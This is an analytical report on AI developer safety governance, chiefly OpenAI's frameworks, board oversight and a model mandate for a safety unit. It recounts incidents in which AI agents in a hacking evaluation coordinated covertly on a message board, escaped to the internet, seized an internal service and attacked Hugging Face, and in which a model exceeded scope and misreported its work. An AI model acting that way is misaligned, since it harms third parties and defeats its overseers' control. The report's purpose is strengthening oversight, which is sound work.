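OpenAI now has two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. They describe many of the same activities, but differences in wording change what the company has promised to do.

| Matter | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with third parties, if it judges deeper testing necessary and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
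| Internal use | Covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and requires safeguards during development for Critical models | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |
| A model at the highest level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards reduce the risk enough |
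| The Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform a written justification, and may propose changes to the framework |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

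OpenAI says it designed the newer framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", mainly in California and the European Union, and that it will keep using the older one where its own practices go further. If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise, its lawyers will naturally have it promise only what the law demands.

Not For Private Gain called the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one and said it cast serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the duties it left out. This criticism is only partly fair. The "will" in the older text has so many conditions that OpenAI could decline outside testing without breaking its commitment. The newer framework also covers much smaller disasters, as well as nuclear risks and harmful manipulation, which the older one doesn't fully track.

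The campaigners' criticism is much stronger on enforcement. OpenAI can face penalties under California's Senate Bill 53 for failing to follow the newer framework, but the rule about halting development and most of the advisory group's powers appear only in the older framework. The newer framework refers to the older one's appendix, but that reference binds the company only weakly to the appendix's contents.

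California is now trying another way to enforce such promises. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If the court agrees, a voluntary promise may have legal force. Until then, a drafter who wants a safety unit's powers to last should put them in the document that somebody can enforce.

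### Triggers and silence

A safety unit can review only the models it is sent, so its mandate needs to define what triggers a review. The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule, such as every six months, but a model's abilities can change a great deal between reviews. The *Preparedness Framework* ties reviews to events instead. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major changes such as letting customers retrain a model, and small updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable. Without the last two triggers, a company could get a modest model approved and then improve it in steps, none of them large enough to count as a new release.

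An exemption can leave a trigger with almost no effect. Under its newer framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases models often could meet that condition much of the time.

Incidents should trigger a review too. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June the company's responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company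 knows whether the board committee heard about any of this at the time. If every unauthorised action by a model had to be reported to the safety unit within a day, people with no stake in finishing the evaluation would at least have had a chance to object.

The mandate must also cover what happens if the unit reviews a model but doesn't reach a decision. OpenAI's leadership can go ahead without its advisory group, so the group can't block a release by failing to meet, but leadership can also treat a slow answer as permission. Requiring the unit's agreement before a release protects against haste but lets a disorganised unit block the company's releases.

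A middle course is to hold the model for a fixed period, say ten working days, and pass the decision to the board committee if the unit hasn't answered by then. This way, the unit loses its influence if it delays, and executives gain nothing by sending it the papers late.

OpenAI's agreements don't make clear whether a release needs the committee's consent. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which would usually mean that a release waits until the committee consents. But the right is to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the *Preparedness Framework* describes only a committee that can review decisions and a board that may reverse them. On that reading, a release goes ahead unless somebody objects. The unpublished contract presumably settles which reading is correct.

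### Access to information and staff

A unit with a veto can still be powerless if it learns about problems only from the people it might overrule. The weakest form of access is a right to receive reports, because someone else chooses what goes into them. The unit can check those reports if it has access to raw test results and monitoring logs. It also needs to talk to engineers without their managers present, since a log may not show that a team skipped a test.

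Under the memorandum, Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything that board regularly receives, plus any other safety and security information its directors see. So he should know as much as the directors do, but this clause doesn't help him if executives keep a problem from them. Another clause gives the nonprofit access to the research, models and employees that it "reasonably requires", which the committee could probably use to question staff directly.

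OpenAI has been more specific about access for outsiders. ITPro reported that the four organisations that began assessing its models in November 2026 can get model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. A mandate could give the internal unit the same access. It could also borrow from the protocols on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

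A right to meetings is a poor substitute for a right to documents. The memorandum gives California's attorney general quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and "timely information" about its operations. A year later, the attorney general alleged in his complaint that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. But OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A clause specifying which documents OpenAI had to provide, and by when, would have left less to dispute.

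### Appointment and removal

Members of a safety unit have a reason not to annoy the chief executive if the chief executive can choose and dismiss them. Caputo's proposal to borrow the Federal Reserve's protections is mainly meant to address this problem.

Caputo argues that a company needs protection at two levels, because a board committee can stand up to the chief executive only if it learns the truth from people further down. In the OpenAI structure he examined in 2024, the testing team reported to the advisory group, which could dismiss a danger the team had found and recommend doing nothing. One-year terms made this worse, because members had little time to learn from earlier decisions. He would therefore have the unit report directly to the board.

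Caputo concedes that such a unit would slow decisions and use money and effort that could otherwise go towards the benefits of AI. American courts have raised similar worries about independent agencies. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal that Congress had given the head of a consumer finance agency. Caputo replies that the case for independence is stronger in a company, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while an AI developer's profits can conflict with the public good.

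The comparison is also imperfect because the Federal Reserve's protections are in a statute, which a president can't repeal alone, whereas a company's board can usually rewrite an internal mandate at its next meeting. So a company needs to back removal protection with a commitment its board can't undo alone, and the October 2025 agreements show what one could look like. A developer could promise to notify a regulator before dismissing the head of its safety unit, or write the protection into that person's employment contract, with a large payment due if the company breaks it.

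Protection from removal can also shield someone who is bad at the job. The usual answer is to allow dismissal only for stated causes, such as misconduct, incapacity or neglect of duty, and to state that an unwelcome recommendation is not a cause. A company can also disband the whole unit, as OpenAI did in 2024 with its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. A mandate should therefore also protect the unit's duties, by requiring the company to name a successor for each one before a reorganisation takes effect.

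#### Directors with two loyalties

The nonprofit's board appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company and can remove them, but this control is weaker than it would be if the two boards had different members. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that directors who sit on both boards would find it hard to keep their duties separate. It also notes that the company's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds majority, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months.

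To reduce the overlap, the agreements required that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two new directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but put each of them on both boards. Not For Private Gain's September review listed the requirement as not yet met.

OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano that month. The shareholders can't use their power of removal against him or Kolter, since neither is a director of the company. Christiano also seems willing to disagree with his colleagues. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that he did not think the AI industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable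 level.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreements, graded the appointment as meeting the minimum but not the intent, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The Delaware announcement allowed every existing overlap to remain, since it requires only that two directors serve on the nonprofit's board alone, and OpenAI could comply by adding a person. California's text may be stricter. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board.

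### Money, staff and standing

A company that can't dismiss its safety unit can still deny it the resources it needs. The *Preparedness Framework* makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for resourcing the safety work, so the people whose decisions that work might obstruct also decide how much of it gets done.

On paper, the nonprofit has a much better arrangement. The company must give it reasonable services and staff without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had used this right to hire anyone for oversight. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its general operations, but the safety committee still appeared to consist of part-time directors without staff of their own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that the company was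 the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

Little seems to have changed since. The *OpenAI Report Card* still questioned the committee's resources in the autumn, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly answered the September review. In its statement about the California lawsuit, OpenAI listed technical reports and stronger safeguards but did not mention staff for the committee or explain what "safety and security" means.

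NASA's experience shows why it matters who funds a safety unit. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the safety offices supporting the shuttle programme depended on the programme itself for most of their funding, which weakened their standing as independent advisers. They also lacked the capacity for detailed analyses of their own, so they couldn't easily challenge the programme's engineers. During the flight, safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but they were passive and gave dissenting engineers no way to be heard.

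The investigators recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. They also wanted an independent technical authority that would control all waivers of technical requirements and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The safety offices already had a formal role in NASA's decisions, but this had evidently not been enough.

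Evidence from banking supports the same conclusion and covers many more organisations. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). The index reflected, among other things, whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

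Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better operating and stock market performance. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next. The link with return on assets is useful in an argument with a finance director, because it suggests that strong risk control didn't simply cost money.

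The study doesn't prove that appointing a powerful risk officer makes a bank safer, because a bank with a cautious culture might both avoid dangerous loans and pay its risk officer well. The index also combines several features, so it's hard to tell which clause a drafter should insist on. And banks could learn from a long record of loan losses, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic harm. Still, the banking and NASA evidence both indicate that an adviser's standing and resources affect whether anyone listens.

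The separate fund that Caputo proposes would let members of the unit oppose a launch without fearing for their salaries. A fixed fund would work less well for testing, because the unit's work grows as the company trains more and larger models. A budget clause could therefore guarantee salaries for several years and give the unit a fixed share of the company's computing power.

Drafters should also consider what the overseers stand to gain. OpenAI's nonprofit holds a warrant for additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases.

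### Overrides, records and review

An executive will eventually want to go ahead against the unit's advice, and may be right to. A mandate can allow this but require the executive to give written reasons. The drafter has to choose who receives them and when. Reasons kept in the executive's own files achieve little, but sending them to the board committee before the decision takes effect gives the committee time to intervene.

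Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning and publishes its own reasoning for major deployments. But the framework doesn't expressly require the chief executive to explain to the group or the board why a recommendation was rejected.

Written reasons are also the only practical way to check whether directors follow the rule that they may consider only the mission, because nobody can see whether a director was thinking about the share price. Directors who give written reasons at least have to justify the decision in terms of the mission, and others can judge whether the justification is convincing. The rule still leaves room for interpretation, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that a faster release does that.

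An executive can avoid a formal override by pressuring the unit until it changes its advice. To make this harder, the unit should file its recommendation before discussing the matter with anyone responsible for the launch. It can still revise the recommendation later, but the first version stays on file.

A records clause should cover technical evidence as well as minutes. According to Not For Private Gain, when the agents crashed OpenAI's server in July 2026, staff accidentally wiped the agents' message board while rebuilding the service. Even an accidental loss like this makes an investigation harder, so the clause should require staff to copy the logs before they repair anything.

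The mandate should also specify who may read the records. In 2025 Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. The public did not learn that the committee had formally requested two delays until Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, but a board could publish the number of overrides and delays each year without revealing much about any model.

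Mandates go out of date quickly in this field. OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the *Preparedness Framework* at least once a year, and expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old. It did not reflect the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt releases, and OpenAI had already rated a model Critical for cybersecurity. The company may have reviewed the framework on time and decided against an update, which its promise allowed.

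A stricter clause would make the mandate expire on a fixed date, but a company could then get rid of its safety unit by doing nothing. A safer clause would keep the old mandate in force after that date and forbid new exceptions to safety rules until the board finishes its review. This would give executives who want flexibility a reason to get the review done. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days, a provision worth copying.

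### Formal power without support

The clauses so far work only if people obey them. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It controlled the commercial company, and its directors had no fiduciary duty to the investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

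The directors had the legal right to act as they did, but employees and investors could make the decision too damaging to uphold. Caputo takes the episode as evidence that institutions alone may not be enough, and he reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the board changed. One could reasonably conclude that a mandate has little force against a popular chief executive.

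The episode is an imperfect test of a safety unit's powers, though. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that they acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Employees who had heard no detailed explanation had little reason to side with the board.

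A mandate can make it easier to win support for a safety decision, though it can't create that support by itself. It can set out how the unit or the board will explain a decision to staff, and give the executive concerned a chance to answer. It can also give the unit smaller powers, such as delaying one release for two weeks. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's shares and jobs, so a board can hardly ever do it. A short delay is much less of a threat, and once the unit has imposed a few, people at the company have seen that the company can survive them.

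### A specimen mandate

The following text is for a developer whose board has a safety committee. The time limits are examples, and a company should set its own to match how fast it works.

1. Scope. This mandate covers every model the Company trains, including models that only its staff use. "Safety and security" always includes severe misuse, loss of control, theft of models and serious harm to users. The Unit settles doubtful cases, and the Chief Executive may appeal to the Board Committee.

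2. Triggers. The Unit reviews each model before internal deployment, before release, and after any material change to its abilities, tools or safeguards. Staff must report any unauthorised action by a model, and any failure of monitoring, to the Unit within 24 hours.

3. Decisions. The Unit decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and recommends what safeguards it needs. The Chief Executive decides on release. Above a threshold, the Board Committee must also approve the release and any internal deployment. Any member of the Unit may pause training, testing or internal use for 24 hours. The Head of the Unit may extend the pause to 14 days, and the Board Committee may extend it further. Until the pause ends, only the Head or the Board Committee may lift it.

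4. Silence. The Unit answers within ten working days of receiving complete papers. If it does not, the model waits and the Board Committee decides within five more. If the Board Committee does not decide, the model still waits, and the full Board must meet within a week.

5. Access. The Unit may see any test result, log, model or document that bears on its work, and may speak to any employee in private. Nobody may penalise an employee for answering.

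6. Appointment and removal. The Board Committee appoints the Head of the Unit for four years. Only the full Board may remove the Head, and only for misconduct, incapacity or neglect of duty. An unwelcome recommendation is none of these. Before any reorganisation, the Company must name a successor for each of the Unit's duties and obtain the Board Committee's consent.

7. Budget. The Board Committee sets the Unit's budget each year, after hearing from the Head. It guarantees salaries for three years and reserves a fixed share of the Company's computing power for testing. No one's pay in the Unit depends on revenue or launch dates.

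8. Overrides. The Unit files its recommendation before discussing it with anyone responsible for the launch. A Chief Executive who rejects it must send written reasons to the Unit and the Board Committee at least three working days before acting. The Board Committee may block the decision.

9. Records. The Unit keeps every recommendation, override, exception and pause for ten years. Staff must preserve the logs of an incident before repairing the system. Each year the Board publishes the number of overrides, exceptions and pauses.

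10. Review. The Board reviews this mandate every 12 months, and whenever a model first reaches the highest threshold. If a review is late, the mandate stays in force and nobody may grant new exceptions. The Company must tell its regulator 30 days before it weakens any clause.

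## Running a decision: from test results to release, delay or halt

A safety decision about a model usually takes seven steps. Staff gather evidence. The safety unit judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, assesses the safeguards and writes a recommendation. An executive decides, the board reviews the decision, and someone then has to check that the conditions it relied on still hold. Each step tends to fail in its own way, and most failures leave signs a board can look for.

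### What goes wrong at each step

Tests can miss what a model does in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When some of OpenAI's staff began using it, they saw failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

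Tests also go out of date. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing in August 2026, scored 100% on one benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included material from the benchmark, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws. A board should be suspicious if staff keep running into problems that no test predicted, or if the unit reports scores only from old tests.

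The usual failure in judging whether a model has met a threshold is delay. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Somebody who dislikes the consequences can always argue about what counts as "many", or ask for one more test. The sign of this failure is that the model's status stays undecided for weeks while work on it continues as normal.

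A unit assessing safeguards may compare them with the previous model's and forget to ask whether they are good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but a board also needs to know what refusal rate would be acceptable, given the other safeguards that apply when the model fails to refuse. If a unit reports the improvement without a required rate, it has probably not decided what that rate should be, which is the hardest part of its job.

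Bad news may be left out of a recommendation before it reaches the executive. A summary may omit a tester's doubts, or the unit may recommend whatever it expects the executive to accept. If a company releases models every few weeks and its safety unit has never recommended a delay, the unit has either been very lucky or has been holding back its concerns.

The executive's step fails if nobody can later establish who decided, when, and on what evidence. This happens easily when a decision emerges from a series of meetings. A signed and dated page listing the evidence prevents it and takes very little effort.

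A board's review can come too late to matter, because directors will find it awkward to object once the company has announced a launch. OpenAI's board committee seems to act earlier. Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

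Asking for data may be the committee's more useful power, since executives can hardly call it unreasonable. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for anything the company had a strong reason to refuse.

The last step, reconsidering an approval when one of its conditions fails, is the easiest to neglect. An approval depends on conditions, such as a model in testing having no internet access. The staff closest to the work will usually be the first to see a condition fail, and they may treat it as a technical fault, fix it and move on. A board reviewing the records will then find a series of small repairs by different teams, with no sign that anyone reconsidered the approval.

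### What a second approval adds

Companies often present several layers of approval as protection against error. The layers give less protection when the people at each one make the same mistakes.

Suppose a safety unit misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and a board misses one 30% of the time. Either can block a release, so a dangerous model gets out only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

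0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06,

or 6%.

A board that sees only the unit's evidence will do much worse. If the unit's tests failed to reveal a danger, the board won't find it in the unit's report. Let q be the probability that the board misses a dangerous model when the unit has already missed it. The combined miss rate is then the unit's own miss rate, 0.2, multiplied by q. It is 6% when q is 0.3, 13% when q is 0.65, and 20% when q is 1, where the second approval adds nothing.

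A board can lower q without repeating all the unit's work. If it hires an outside tester who finds half of the dangerous models the unit missed, q falls to 0.5 and the combined rate falls to 10%. Talking privately to a few engineers might also help, and costs less.

The board's independence matters more when an executive can overrule the unit. If the unit misses 20% of dangerous models and the chief executive rejects one in ten of its correct warnings, management lets through 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 28% of dangerous models. A board with independent evidence that catches 70% of these cuts the share to 8.4%, but a board that hears only the chief executive's account may leave it at 28%.

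Extra layers also delay safe models. If the unit and the board each wrongly and independently block 10% of them, the company will delay 19% of its safe releases. Executives will complain, and directors may respond by deferring to the unit, which reduces the delays but pushes q back towards 1.

No developer knows its true miss rates, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Still, OpenAI's board committee appears to lack staff, which suggests a high q. OpenAI accepts the same reasoning for its technical defences, and its report on the Hugging Face incident recommends several overlapping, independent controls.

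### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The sequence below comes from two OpenAI documents, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

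| Date | What happened | Decision at OpenAI, and who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal service | None known |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices this and the messages | No known halt or wider response; the team is unnamed |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required |
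| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service; responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | Security responders take it offline, repair it and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | Somebody approves or allows the restart; OpenAI does not say who |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and, from 11 July, compromise parts of Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI doesn't notice |
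| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | Responders stop the evaluation and inform Hugging Face; teams report to executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Not named |

Some OpenAI staff knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, though Metz and Stone, reporting for Bloomberg, attributed that knowledge to the company. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know that the message board existed, and OpenAI now counts poor escalation among the causes of the incident.

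Under the specimen mandate in the previous section, the team would have had to tell the safety unit within 24 hours. That rule depends on what a model did, so it applies even if staff don't recognise how important the behaviour is. But OpenAI calls cheating by models a common problem in training, and a unit told of every instance could overlook the serious ones. OpenAI is now writing triggers based on severity, which will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Either trigger would have applied to the events of late May.

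The on-call staff on 27 June had worked out that agents in the evaluation were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the evaluation continue. One plausible reason is that the evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so hacking looked normal. By ruling out an intruder, the staff had answered the question that security teams usually face, but alignment researchers were better placed to judge whether a model was exceeding its limits.

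Here, too, the matter would have gone to the safety unit by the next day under a mandate, and any member could have paused the evaluation. But the mandate couldn't have guaranteed a pause, because the unit might have found the on-call staff's explanation convincing.

The restart on 7 July is much harder to defend. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But responders didn't need hindsight on 5 July, because they had just found that agents had taken over an internal service and created their own account on it. Hacking evaluations were running again within two days. The repairs blocked the route that responders had found, but the agents found another one the day after the restart.

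By then staff had noticed the message board at least twice, in late May and on 27 June. The leaders responsible for the response in July still hadn't heard about it, so they judged the repairs without knowing what the agents had been using the service for. Requiring a safety unit's consent to the restart might have brought the message board to their attention, because somebody would have had to ask what else was known about the evaluation.

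The specimen mandate wouldn't clearly have required that consent. It restricts who may lift a pause that the unit has ordered, but in this case security staff, not the unit, had taken the service offline. The mandate should also say that after a serious unauthorised action by a model, similar work may resume only with the unit's written consent. If the model gained control of a company system, the board committee should have to consent as well.

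The incident exposed a second gap, in the list of events that trigger a review. The specimen requires a review before internal deployment and before release, but a hacking test can be dangerous earlier than that. OpenAI ran this test without its usual production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It also ran the test without the monitoring it used on much of its other work. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Someone should have had to approve the combination of persistent models, tasks that may have been impossible and no monitoring. The unit could handle such approvals with a one-page form for each hazardous test.

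OpenAI took time to stop the models even after it had identified the problem. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The right to halt a model is less useful if nobody has a list of where the model is running.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the board committee would oversee the review of the incident. OpenAI has also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were unclear in July.

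### Safety cases

Developers can connect a warning with the decision it affects by writing down the decision's assumptions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in industries where failures kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

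A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that another month of training won't let the model interfere with outside systems. Three narrower claims would support it: the model rarely tries to break its limits, the training environment will contain it if it does, and monitors will stop it if containment fails. Each would be backed by evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out of the environment. The safety case would also list its assumptions, for instance that agents working on separate tasks can't communicate.

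A safety case of this kind would have been useful in late May 2026. The team that saw agents exchanging messages would have had evidence against a written assumption, and a company could have a rule that approval lapses when an assumption turns out to be false. Staff would only have had to report that the safety case was wrong, without having to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration because each generation of models brings new abilities, which make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

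The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical advice. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and have AI agents attack the training environments to find weaknesses. They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and stop work if set limits are exceeded. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and use live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run automatically.

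Several of these points match failures in the summer's incident. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover internal or public deployment. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. Together with its safety reviews between stages, these may close part of the gap.

The main danger with a safety case is that the people who write it set out to prove what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. A training team that has booked a great deal of computing power will also be tempted to assume its model is safe. The safety unit should therefore ask somebody outside the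 team to try to refute the case, and attach that person's objections to the version the decision maker reads.

### Decisions to delay or halt

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that show how this process works under pressure. The public record contains much more about what the companies decided than about who made the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided |
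|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Not named |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | Not named |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity and that its safeguards are sufficient for release | Not named; the 2025 framework assigns these assessments to the Safety Advisory Group and the release decision to leadership |
| 20 September | OpenAI halts work on its most capable models | Not named |
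| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra | Not named; the head of safety systems gave the reasons |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a wait before internal research use | Chief executive Dario Amodei announced both |

#### Astra

OpenAI acted quickly on its first evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it told the public the next day. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored the rest. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company also told the US government voluntarily. OpenAI was right to strengthen controls while it was in doubt, and doing so made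 25 more days of testing less harmful than they might have been.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company planned to release, and a longer pause for its largest run. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. He used "we", so it's unclear from his statement who made the decision.

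The weak point was the standard Astra had to meet. OpenAI had not updated its framework, which contained no specific safeguards for the Critical level. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody can design good protection against an ability they have never seen, but people who write a standard after testing a model already know which requirements it would fail. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by having its board committee approve the standard before the safety unit measured Astra against it.

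The order of events also makes it hard to check whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. It restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. It may well have settled both points internally before the restart. A dated record of each judgement would show whether it did.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

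Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was worse than its predecessor at reporting its work and staying within scope; for example, it sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

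The model was also less likely to give up when a task got difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. Training a model to persist can evidently make it more likely to ignore limits, which was also part of the problem in July.

OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have caught this problem, because they concern what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in how it behaved. A safety unit therefore needs the right to object to a model's behavior even when the model is no more capable than one already on the market.

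The decision is only modest evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch. Altman described it as part of the "normal course" of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra had also been out for less than a month, so commercial and safety interests largely supported the same decision. A better test would be a model that customers badly wanted and only the safety unit thought dangerous.

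#### The 11-day halt

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training without internet access reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within minutes and staff stopped the run a few hours later, Mint reports. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. The research model was separate from GPT-6.1 Astra.

During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found several more ways out of it, which the company closed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI also decided to keep frontier models off the live internet during training.

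OpenAI responded much better in September than it had in the summer. After agents reached the internet on 26 May, it took 55 days to stop the evaluation that led to the attack. In September, it halted its most advanced work almost immediately after a smaller breach. It also handled the restart better, looking for other weaknesses before resuming, whereas in July it had fixed the one it knew about and carried on.

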